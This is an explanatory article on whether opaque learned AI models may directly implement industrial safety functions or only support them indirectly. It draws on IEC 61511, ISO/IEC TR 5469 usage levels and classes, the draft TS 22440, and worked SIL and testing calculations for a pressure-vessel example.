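# Opaque AI in Safety Functions: Direct Control or Indirect Support

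## Safety functions, safety loops and opaque AI

Chemical plants, factory machines, road vehicles and nuclear reactors have protective systems that take actions such as closing a valve, halting a robot or shutting down a reactor when something else goes wrong. Engineers call each such action a safety function, and they have traditionally built safety functions from parts whose behaviour they can trace from input to output. They cannot trace the behaviour of large learned AI models in this way. Designers of protective systems therefore have to decide whether an AI component that nobody can fully inspect may carry out a safety function itself, or may only support safety from outside it, for example by advising operators.

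Many practitioners accept AI in a supporting role, provided someone has analysed the hazards and put mitigations in place, but resist it inside the safety function. The IET, a British professional body, describes similar current practice under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Its guidance states that AI components "may not be used to directly implement safety-related applications", though engineers must still consider their effect on safety. It does not rule out AI as an element of a safety system once the technology is suitable. In *AI and Functional safety* (2024), the Norwegian researchers Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig foresee AI inside a safety function only in rare cases, and would first consider using it for repetitive work around the function, such as classifying failure records.

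Most of the vocabulary comes from process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas, and paper. Their standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511, which the British safety regulator HSE treats as relevant good practice. The first edition, IEC's *Functional Safety* (2003), defined the main terms. A second edition replaced it in 2016, and the amended text, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), still covers every device from sensor to valve and grades safety functions by how dependable they must be.

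### The pressure vessel

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), by a Honeywell safety engineer, gives the example of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and can withstand 5 bar. An ordinary control loop holds the pressure at 3 bar by adjusting a control valve. If that valve sticks open and the pressure climbs to 3.75 bar, separate equipment acts. A pressure sensor sends its reading to a logic solver, a dedicated controller that compares the reading with the limit, and the logic solver cuts the power to a shutdown valve, which closes. If this equipment also fails, a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar.

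The safety function is to close the shutdown valve when the pressure passes 3.75 bar. The sensor, logic solver and valve that carry it out form a safety loop, which IEC calls a safety instrumented function. The loop is designed to reach a safe state, in which the valve is closed and the pressure is no longer rising. Goteti's valve closes when it loses power, so a cut cable also puts the process in the safe state. IEC normally requires the loop to hold the safe state until someone resets it, and requires a manual means of tripping the valve, such as an emergency stop button, that does not pass through the logic solver. Some processes have no safe state to rest in and are safe only while something keeps controlling them. An aircraft in flight is an example from outside the process industries.

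The safety loop and the relief valve are each a protection layer, a safeguard that can stop the accident whatever started it and whether or not the other safeguards work. Because the layers are independent, Goteti can multiply their probabilities of failure. He assumes that the control loop fails once in ten years, that the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, and that a rupture always leads to ignition and kills one person. With the relief valve as the only protection layer, these assumptions give one fatal explosion per thousand years. His target is one per 100,000 years, so the safety loop must reduce the risk by another factor of 100 by failing on no more than one demand in a hundred. Goteti also adds a high-pressure alarm at 3.5 bar but does not count it as reducing the risk, because it runs in the same controller whose failure starts the accident, and that failure may also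 disable the alarm.

Engineers keep the protective system separate from the ordinary control system for the same reason. The control system runs continuously, while the safety loop may go years without being needed. If both relied on one pressure sensor, a stuck reading could cause the control system to raise the pressure and keep the logic solver from detecting the rise. Under IEC's rules, a control system that does not meet the safety standard must be separate enough not to compromise the safety loop, though the two may exchange data. Designers may not assume that such a control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. If they count it as a protection layer, they must credit it with a risk reduction factor of less than ten.

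Whether a component belongs to the safety system depends on how it can affect that system. When one system runs both safety and non-safety functions, IEC holds all the hardware and software that can impair a safety function to the strictest requirements that apply to any of those functions. When the response to a dangerous fault depends on an operator answering an alarm, the alarm is part of the safety system. An AI tool that only advises people may therefore be more closely connected to a safety function than its description suggests. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, grades the closeness of this connection into usage levels.

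### How dependable the loop must be

Each safety function must reach a specified safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. For a function that acts on demand, like the vessel's, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails to act when the pressure rises. A dangerous failure of a continuous function can cause harm with no other fault present, as when a controller stops cooling a reaction that would otherwise run away. Failure "on demand" makes little sense for such a function, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour. They normally also use the hourly measure for functions that face more than one demand a year.

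| SIL | Function acting on demand: average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Continuous function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, by changing the process or adding other layers of protection. Goteti specifies SIL 2 for the vessel, which means a risk reduction of at least 100.

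The PFD applies to the whole loop, since a failure in any part leaves the valve open. For each part, Goteti uses the rate λ of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and the interval T between tests. A hidden fault arises on average halfway between two tests, so the part's average PFD is roughly λ × T / 2. With yearly tests, a sensor that fails this way once in 100 years contributes 0.005, a logic solver that does so once in 1,000 years contributes 0.0005, and an ordinary valve that does so once in 10 years contributes 0.05. The total is 0.0555, which reaches only SIL 1. Monthly tests reduce it to below 0.005. Adding a second shutdown valve, so that either valve can stop the flow, reduces it to 0.008 with yearly tests. Either change brings the loop to SIL 2. The logic solver, the part that a learned model would most naturally replace, accounts for less than one per cent of the original total.

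### Random and systematic failure

These calculations cover random hardware failures, such as a corroded spring, an overheated circuit or a stuck seal. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many similar parts is steady enough to measure. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or operating procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If an engineer enters 5.75 bar in the logic solver instead of the specified 3.75, the loop will not respond to a dangerous rise in pressure until the vessel is already past its limit. Replacing the parts would not correct the setting, and Goteti's formula would still give 0.008 because it does not count systematic failures.

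Software faults count as systematic because a program does not wear out. Any mistake in it is there from the start and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives. Duplicate hardware helps against random failures because two valves seldom stick at the same time, but two logic solvers running the same faulty program fail together. According to the IEC, engineers cannot put a statistical rate on systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that cause them. Goteti goes further and says that no mathematical model for these failures currently exists.

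Safety engineers therefore reduce systematic faults by controlling the development process. They write requirements that someone else can verify, restrict the programming languages, trace tests back to the specification and bring in independent assessors. These measures become stricter at higher SILs. A SIL 2 claim needs an estimate of random hardware failures and evidence of disciplined development to address the faults that estimate doesn't cover. AI weakens the development evidence much more than it affects the hardware estimate.

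### How a learned model gets its behaviour

In a conventional logic solver, a programmer has written the rule: if the pressure exceeds 3.75 bar, close the valve. Nobody writes the rule in a learned model. Developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs match a collection of examples. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the process with fitting a straight line to points on a graph. The simplest neural network they discuss has the form

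F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the list of inputs, φ is a fixed curve, and v, w and b are the numbers that training sets. Each term in the sum adds one adjustable bend to the overall shape. Training repeats a short cycle: compute the outputs for the examples, measure the total error with a chosen cost function, and shift the weights a little in the direction that shrinks it. Larger networks feed the results of one such layer into the next, and may have millions of weights or more.

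For the vessel, a model of this kind might use the last ten minutes of pressure, temperature, inflow and valve position readings to estimate whether the pressure is about to rise out of control. Its advantage is that it could act before the pressure reaches a fixed limit.

A model can fit its training examples well and still be unsuitable for the problem. Braband and Schäbe cite four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. By the usual measures, a straight line fits all four equally well, but only one is an ordinary scatter around a line. Another follows a curve, a third contains an outlier, and in the fourth a single remote point determines the slope. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the form of the model has to suit the problem and that the training data have to represent the situations the system will later encounter.

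That last condition fails under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. The developers may have trained the vessel's model on two years of operation with one feedstock and one make of sensor. If the plant then changes supplier, or a technician fits a sensor that responds faster, the inputs no longer resemble the training examples. The formula still produces a number, with no indication that the inputs have changed. A fixed limit can also be unsuitable for a new feedstock, but an engineer can work out from the rule what it will do. Myklebust and colleagues list such changes, including a new camera with a different resolution, among the problems that can arise in operation even when a system complies with the safety standards. A well-run plant also produces few records of dangerous pressure rises, so a protective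 system's model is likely to have the fewest training examples of the conditions it must respond to.

### Opacity, randomness and learning during use

An AI component is opaque when nobody can fully derive or check its behaviour from its internal design. The developer can print out every weight, but no single weight stands for 3.75 bar, so a reviewer cannot match each one to a requirement. Myklebust and colleagues describe training as an indirect implementation of the specification. IET singles out deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, because the resulting models are particularly difficult to see into and validate. Opacity comes in degrees, however, and a simple learned model such as a straight line fitted to data has only two parameters, which anyone can read.

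Opacity is different from randomness and from learning during use, though discussions of AI in safety systems often conflate them. Myklebust and colleagues list lack of explainability and non-deterministic output as separate challenges. Randomness means that the same input can produce different outputs, as when a chatbot picks its next word partly by chance. Learning during use means that the weights keep changing after installation, so the model in service is no longer the one that engineers tested. Developers can remove both by freezing the weights and taking out the element of chance. On the same hardware with the same arithmetic, the network will then always return the same output for the same input. It is still just as opaque, because an engineer cannot say what it will return for an untried input without running it. A system can also learn during use without being opaque, as does a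 controller that re-estimates one coefficient each night from the day's data.

The distinction affects how engineers classify an AI error. A frozen network that gives the wrong output for some pattern of pressure and temperature will do so each time the pattern recurs, which fits IEC's definition of a systematic failure. Braband and Schäbe nevertheless count such errors as random. They treat ordinary software as deterministic, with systematic errors only, but attribute to AI "a random behavior of the software itself", and they would count its errors toward the loop's limit on random dangerous failures. This description is wrong for a frozen network. Chance enters through which examples the developers collected and which situations the plant produces. Engineers can still count the errors as Braband and Schäbe propose if the situations in service come from the same distribution as those in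 the tests. The proportion that the network gets wrong is then a probability that they can add to the PFD.

With two shutdown valves, the vessel's hardware already uses 0.008 of the 0.01 probability of failure on demand that SIL 2 permits. That leaves 0.002 for the model, so it could miss no more than one dangerous pressure rise in 500. Establishing this rate by testing is a separate problem, and the result no longer holds if the input distribution shifts.

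## What counts as a direct or an indirect role

An AI component has a direct role if its output determines whether or how a safety function acts. One example is a model inside the safety loop that determines whether the shutdown valve closes, to which the limit of one missed pressure rise in 500 applies. An AI component has an indirect role if it is outside the safety function but can still affect safety, for example by changing how often the pressure reaches 3.75 bar.

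To tell the roles apart, an engineer can imagine the component giving its worst possible output at the moment the pressure passes the limit. If the valve might then stay open, the role is direct. If the valve would close regardless, the role is still indirect when an earlier output could have prompted an operator to raise the pressure or delayed the test that would have found the valve stuck. The component has no safety role only if none of its outputs, at any time, could affect the safety function or the demands on it.

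ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), turns these distinctions into a grading scheme. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, which informs engineers but sets no requirements. It starts from the premise that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

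### Three relations between AI and safety functions

TR 5469 covers three relations between AI and safety functions. AI can be part of a safety function, like a model in the vessel's logic solver. Conventional safety functions can protect equipment that AI controls, as when a neural network adjusts the vessel's ordinary control valve and a separate loop can shut off the flow. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop safety functions. Slides from an IET webinar describe the same three positions more plainly: in the safety loop, protected by a conventional safety system, and part of the off-line tool-chain.

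Some AI tools that affect safety fit none of these descriptions. In the IET blog post *Six Honest Serving Men of AI Functional Safety*, the engineer Russell Bee gives the example of an AI agent that approves work permits for safety-critical equipment. The agent controls no equipment and designs no safety function, but if it wrongly approves a permit, a crew could dismantle a shutdown valve while the vessel is under pressure. TR 5469 classifies such a tool at usage level C, but its methods concern guards and protective devices. It offers no methodology for AI in inherently safe design or in information for users, so it is more useful for classifying an advisory tool than for assuring one.

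### Usage levels and technology classes

The scheme has two axes. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how the AI component relates to the safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far existing safety methods can assure the component. The table summarizes TR 5469's guidance for each combination.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
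| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make the system's decisions automatically | Existing standards | A suitable set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions, as in diagnostics | Existing standards | A suitable set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Existing standards | A suitable set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
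| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | A suitable set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Existing standards | A suitable set of requirements | No suitable methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

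Level A1 is a direct role, and levels B and C are indirect. At the B levels, the AI is absent when the safety function runs, although its mistakes may remain in the finished design. Level A2 fits neither role neatly. For example, a diagnostic model that checks for a sticking valve is part of the safety system but doesn't control when the valve closes. According to a note in TR 5469, the assessment of such a model can change depending on how much the system's safety relies on the diagnosis.

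A component is in class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A straight line fitted to the temperature and pressure of a sealed gas vessel might qualify, since the relationship is known from physics and a reviewer can check the two fitted numbers. A component is in class II if existing standards cover only part of what is needed but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest, and in class III if they cannot identify such methods.

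The boundary between classes II and III depends on a procedure that TR 5469 calls the three-stage realization principle, which Egawa and Mariani (2022) presented in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on the draft. The stages are acquiring data, deriving a model from data and human knowledge, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, such as robustness or verifiability, then find methods that deliver each property and set criteria for accepting the result. For the vessel's model, they might have to define what counts as a correct warning, over what range of pressures and feedstocks, and how much testing is enough. The model is in class II if they can find methods and set criteria for every property they need, and in class III if they need a property that no known method can deliver.

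Opaque AI can therefore be class II rather than class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall into one of these two classes, and the additional methods work better in some applications than in others. The same kind of network could be class II when it reads one gauge under fixed lighting and class III when it recognises people in any weather. A single component can also contain elements of different classes. The software library that multiplies a network's weights is ordinary code and can be class I even when the trained model that uses it is not.

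In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' occupational safety institute, criticised both axes when TR 5469 was still a draft. They objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. A camera model that stops a slow toy-sorting arm and one that stops a welding robot are both A1, so a usage level cannot replace a SIL. They also objected that the classes depend only on compliance with standards, even though the document was written because those standards did not address AI. They would have preferred to classify a technique by its own features, such as its complexity. The published text calls such factors highly relevant to classification, but its class definitions still refer to standards and methods.

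For class III, the table in TR 5469 has a single entry for all levels from A1 to C: at the time of publication, "no appropriate set of properties with related methods and techniques is known" that would reduce the risk sufficiently. The surrounding text repeats this for class III components in general, with no exception for level C. The entry changes only at level D, where engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards regardless of class. TR 5469 therefore draws the line for class III between levels C and D, which does not support the shorthand that opaque AI is unacceptable inside a safety function and acceptable outside it.

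A technical report cannot ban class III AI at level C, or even at A1. There is also a reason to treat the two levels differently in practice. According to a note, level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the vessel meets its target with the AI switched off or giving wrong answers, nobody needs a method for proving that the AI reduces risk. At A1 the safety function fails whenever the AI does, so the lack of such methods matters a great deal. This difference is probably the best defence of practitioners who accept opaque AI in supporting roles. However, the argument is an inference from the note, and it applies only to a component whose errors the rest of the plant can tolerate.

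### Indirect influence and no influence

A component qualifies for level D only if it is outside the safety function and has "no impact on the safety function due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The example in TR 5469 is a sandbox or a hypervisor, software that prevents one program from interfering with others on the same computer. Level C requires only that the component be outside the safety function. The example for level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act.

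The vessel shows why the demand rate matters. It meets its target of one fatal explosion per 100,000 years assuming the pressure exceeds 3.75 bar only once in ten years. Suppose the plant installs an AI adviser that recommends pressures for better yield, and operators who follow its advice raise the pressure above 3.75 bar once every two years. The explosion rate rises fivefold, to one per 20,000 years, even though the sensor, logic solver and valves still perform as specified. A hypervisor would not prevent this, because the AI affects the vessel through the operators.

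The same reasoning applies when AI controls the equipment directly. A neural network that adjusts the control valve is outside the safety loop, but each time it fails to control the pressure, it places a demand on that loop. AI used this way will nearly always be at level C, even if it is perfectly separated from the safety loop electronically.

A designer who mistakes level C for level D could install a model that cannot be assured and that changes after its tests, while operators act on its output. At level D, class III techniques can be used under existing risk reduction concepts, and TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning in service. At levels A1 to C, all learning must take place during development.

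Advisory tools are easy to misclassify. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) assigns level D to a model that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread, because the emergency shutdown is independent of the model. That independence is good evidence that the model cannot disable the shutdown, but level C fits the wording of TR 5469 better. The forecasts are meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, which would reduce the demand rate, and TR 5469 gives reducing the demand rate as its example of level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could also delay an operator who would otherwise have acted.

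An output can be called "advisory" whatever its effect on safety. A monthly summary of energy use can be advisory and at level D if nobody bases a safety-related decision on it. Advice on operating pressure is at level C. If a model's recommendation is the only thing that prompts an operator to carry out a required emergency action, the model is part of the safety function, even if its supplier calls it advisory.

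### Five cases

A camera model that stops a robot when it sees a person is at level A1, because its output decides whether the robot reaches its safe state, which is being stopped. Missing a person is a dangerous failure. A false sighting only interrupts production, but frequent false stops may tempt staff to disable the model. If a conventional laser scanner already provides all the required risk reduction and the camera model can only add earlier stops, the model is at level C, since the scanner still protects anyone the model misses. It is not at level D, because it changes how often the scanner has to act. Workers used to early stops may also start to walk closer to the robot.

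Ranking alarms is normally a level C task. Goteti gave the vessel's alarm at 3.5 bar no credit, so his calculation assumes that no operator responds to it. If a model puts this alarm at the bottom of a long list, operators may miss a chance to avoid a shutdown, but the calculated risk stays the same. If the designers had relied on operators to catch most pressure rises, the alarm would be part of the safety system. A model able to hide it would then help determine whether a safety function acts, which is level A1. Designers can avoid this by using a separate display, which the model cannot reorder, for any alarm they rely on.

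The level of a model that proposes trip settings, such as the vessel's 3.75 bar, depends on how a proposal becomes a setting. If an engineer checks each proposal during design and enters it by hand, the model is at level B1, since the loop it helps to develop acts automatically. A later change of setting is a design change and needs the same treatment. If the model writes settings straight to the logic solver of a running plant, it is at level A1, because a setting of 5.75 bar would keep the valve open just as a wrong decision at the critical moment would. The engineer's check is valuable in this case because the proposal is a single number. Without knowing how the model arrived at it, the engineer can compare it with the strength of the vessel and how fast the pressure can rise.

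A maintenance model that extends the interval between valve tests can change the loop's SIL. With one valve and monthly tests, the vessel's loop has a PFD just below 0.005, well within SIL 2. If the model extends the interval to three months, the valve alone contributes 0.0125 and the loop drops to SIL 1, even though no device has changed. Engineers can prevent this by setting a maximum interval from the PFD calculation. At two months the total is about 0.009, which is still SIL 2. A model that only schedules tests within that limit is at level C. If the engineers instead justify a longer interval by the model's estimate that the valve is healthy, they are relying on the model to find the faults that the test would have found. The model is then a diagnostic on which the SIL depends, so A2 is the better classification even if the software runs on a maintenance server.

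The last case is a language model that drafts shutdown logic for an engineer to approve. The model is at level B1 because TR 5469 distinguishes B1 from B2 by whether the function under development can decide automatically, and shutdown logic does. The engineer's approval does not move the model to B2. The model is probably also in class III, for which TR 5469 gives no suitable methods, but the engineers do not have to assure the model itself. Its output is ordinary code, and they can trace each line to the specification and test it as if a colleague had written it.

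That defence depends on the quality of the review. An engineer who starts from a plausible draft may overlook a missing condition that they would have noticed when working from the specification. The IET blog post also mentions language models that generate safety evidence. If the same model writes both the logic and its tests, one misreading of the specification can appear in both, and the tests will pass. Someone else should therefore write the tests from the specification, without using the model's draft.

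### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. BSI's proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, justifies it on the grounds that existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The main change is that TS 22440 will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 is descriptive. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 provides requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 examples of application.

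The three relations remain, but two are broader. Conventional safety functions may now protect any "system using AI technology", where TR 5469 referred to AI-controlled equipment. The design and development relation now includes verification, so an AI tool that writes tests for shutdown logic would clearly be in scope. BSI adds that the series considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

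The grading scheme may change too. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a consultancy with an engineer on the working group, advertised a June webinar on the draft that would explain how the concepts abbreviated as SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP relate to each other. The scheme in TR 5469 uses none of these abbreviations. Engineers who classify a component under TR 5469 now may have to classify it again.

Requirements could also apply to AI uses that contribute too little to safety to be assigned a SIL. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, notes that some people want only light regulation below SIL 1. He heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, and would still ask developers of such systems for requirements management, version control and solid proof that the concept works. He describes this as the working group's direction. Many level C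 tools are below SIL 1, so these requirements could affect indirect roles more than direct ones.

TS 22440 was still a draft in mid-2026. The voting and comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and Reynolds & Moore based their 30 June webinar on a draft. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the specification as under development. In a session abstract, the functional safety company exida says the path has been longer than initially anticipated and leaves open whether the proposed methods suit the task or crucial ones are still missing. TR 5469 was also delayed. Steimers and Bömer expected it in mid-2022, and Egawa and Mariani in summer 2023, but it was published in January 2024.

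Publication will not make TS 22440 law. Slides from an International Society of Automation event (ISA, 2024) show a further route from the specification to a European standard and then to a harmonised standard, which manufacturers can use to demonstrate compliance with EU legislation. According to the slides, certification bodies will expect technical reports and specifications to be followed before that route is complete.

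## The argument against opaque AI in a safety function

The case for keeping opaque AI out of safety functions does not depend on how ISO and IEC finish TS 22440. It starts from what engineers need to know about any safety function before they rely on it, and it has four premises:

1. Engineers need justified confidence that a safety function meets its SIL.
2. For software, that confidence comes from understanding the design as well as from testing.
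3. Opaque AI does not allow that understanding.
4. Testing alone cannot replace it.

If all four premises hold, nobody can justify relying on a safety function whose action depends on opaque AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) defend premises 2 to 4 in detail in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They would still allow AI in critical systems, but because they think nobody can yet assure the AI itself, they would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, the view that careful training, testing and internal safeguards can make the AI component itself dependable enough.

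### Confidence at a safety integrity level

The standards give engineers no way to compare the failure rates of AI and conventional software, as Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. The probability targets exclude software faults, which count as systematic. For these faults, each SIL instead requires certain development measures, but the standards define no metric for how effective those measures must be. Similarly, in aviation, Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, quotes a warning in the aircraft software standard DO-178C that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do random hardware failures. Critics of AI may therefore be asking it to meet a numerical target that conventional software has never had to meet.

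This objection is right about the standards, but the target of one fatal explosion per 100,000 years covers both stuck valves and wrong outputs. If a model misses one dangerous pressure rise in 20, explosions are at least five times too frequent, however engineers classify the misses. The objection is also right that nobody can call AI worse than conventional software by a measured factor, because there is no measured failure rate for conventional software to compare against. The dispute therefore has to be about the quality of the evidence. Adler and Klaes would accordingly replace the tables of measures with a safety case for each system, an argument that the chosen measures are sufficient for it.

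Published error rates are a poor substitute for that evidence. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate for common tasks between one in 10 and one in 1,000, far above the SIL 4 limit of one in 10,000. Lohn reported that the best image classifiers of 2020 still failed more than once in 100 uses. He calculated that a model processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail less than once in 1,000 hours. These figures are old and come from general classification tasks, where many errors are not dangerous, such as confusing two breeds of dog. A model that overlooks a person in one frame may also find them a tenth of a second later. A SIL is based on how often the function fails to act when needed.

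### Understanding the design

In conventional practice, engineers describe a system at three levels: the requirements (what it must achieve in the plant), the specification (how it must behave) and the implementation (the code that runs). Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking of a design into three tasks. Intent means showing that the specification fulfils the requirements, and correctness means showing that the implementation fulfils the specification. Innocuity means showing that any part of the implementation not needed to meet the requirements, such as the unused functions in a mathematics library, does no harm.

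Engineers often carry out the last two tasks by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that their tests have run.

| Check | Fixed limit of 3.75 bar | Learned model that recognises dangerous trends |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An engineer calculates whether closing the valve at 3.75 bar stops the rise in time | Nobody has written down which patterns of readings call for closing the valve |
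| Correctness | A reviewer finds the line that compares the reading with 3.75 | No particular weight corresponds to a requirement |
| Innocuity | A reviewer asks what every other line is for | A reviewer cannot tell necessary weights from those that produce an unwanted response |
| Code coverage | One test above the limit and one below run both branches | A single test runs nearly all the code |

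Code coverage is a misleading measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In a conventional program, different behaviour usually comes from different branches, so an untested branch points to an untested behaviour. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, and the differences in its behaviour come from the weights. Testing it on one ordinary reading can therefore produce coverage close to 100 per cent while showing almost nothing about how it responds to a dangerous reading.

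The missing specification makes verification difficult even before anyone examines the code. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, lists it among the problems of verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and the difficulty of isolating particular behaviours. Developers often use machine learning because they can't write the rule themselves. They can train a model on thousands of pictures of people without being able to define a person in terms of pixels, so a reviewer has no exact definition to check the model against.

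Engineers already use some software that they haven't examined, such as bought-in components with no design records. This counts against premise 2. Safety practice also has a "proven in use" route, in which a long record of operation without failure supports the claim that a component is dependable. Braband and Schäbe considered this route for AI but judged the necessary hours hard to accumulate, and concluded that assessors would have to analyse the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare older methods for commercial components and software of uncertain pedigree to their own approach, in which engineers take little or no credit for the unexamined part and rely on what they build around it. The precedent of using unexamined software therefore supports opaque AI with safeguards around it much better than opaque AI on its own.

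Premise 3 depends on the state of research, which could change. Developers hope that a network that fits its training examples will also work on similar inputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby say developers have no strong method to guarantee this. Researchers have begun to link some learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still judged this to be some way short of the understanding that assurance requires.

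Mathematical theory doesn't fill the gap either. Braband and Schäbe cite theorems showing that a network with enough terms can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for such a function, but not that training has found them or that the true boundary between safe and dangerous conditions is continuous.

Braband and Schäbe think a different kind of understanding could be enough. An assessor would treat the AI as a mathematical model with probabilistic errors and calculate how often it errs. In their simplest example, a classifier sorts objects into two groups by comparing a single score with a threshold z, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For the vessel, the model would keep the valve open below z and close it above. If dangerous pressure rises have an average score m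 and a spread (standard deviation) σ, the proportion that the model misses is

Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that m is 6, σ is 1 and the threshold is 3. The model then misses Φ(−3), or about 0.00135, which fits within the 0.002 that the vessel's hardware leaves for it. If σ is really 1.2, the model misses Φ(−2.5), or about 0.0062, three times the allowance. An engineer with 30 recorded dangerous rises could not reliably tell these two spreads apart.

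Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. A SIL depends on the tail of that distribution, where data are scarcest and a wrong assumption about the shape matters most. An engineer may be able to justify the assumed shape for a simple model with a known physical basis, but nobody knows the shape for a deep network that processes camera images, so the evidence has to come from tests.

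### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a function fails on a proportion p of demands. The chance that it passes n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs n large enough for a function that bad to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

The same rule applies to hours of continuous operation. The table shows the evidence needed for the most lenient failure rate at each SIL, assuming the tester sees no failures.

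| SIL | PFD below | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour below | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Braband and Schäbe also give 300 million hours for SIL 4 and 3 million for SIL 1, the latter corresponding to the strict end of the SIL 1 range. Running copies in parallel shortens the calendar time, so 1,000 identical devices could accumulate the 30 million hours for SIL 3 in under three and a half years. Parallel testing is still too slow for the most demanding uses. Bloomfield and Rushby take the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, for which even a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years with a single copy. With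 1,000 copies it would still take more than a century, and a billion hours is only a third of what the 95 per cent rule requires.

Conventional software can avoid this much testing because engineers know something about it before they start. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has about an even chance of running for another n. If engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure, according to conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical result that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. If a new system has few copies and needs confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure is enough. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second year, and so on.

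This method does little for opaque AI, because the initial confidence comes from examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman, who criticizes building up a record in this way, accepts it only where engineers start with that confidence.

However, the number of tests needed is manageable at the lower targets for functions that act on demand. The vessel's model is allowed to miss one dangerous rise in 500, so its developers need about 1,500 demands without a miss. At one demand every ten years, the real vessel would take 15,000 years to produce them, but a simulator might do so in an afternoon. Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that no one can ever run enough tests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could be adequate for some AI systems with modest targets, but add that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid in the required sense.

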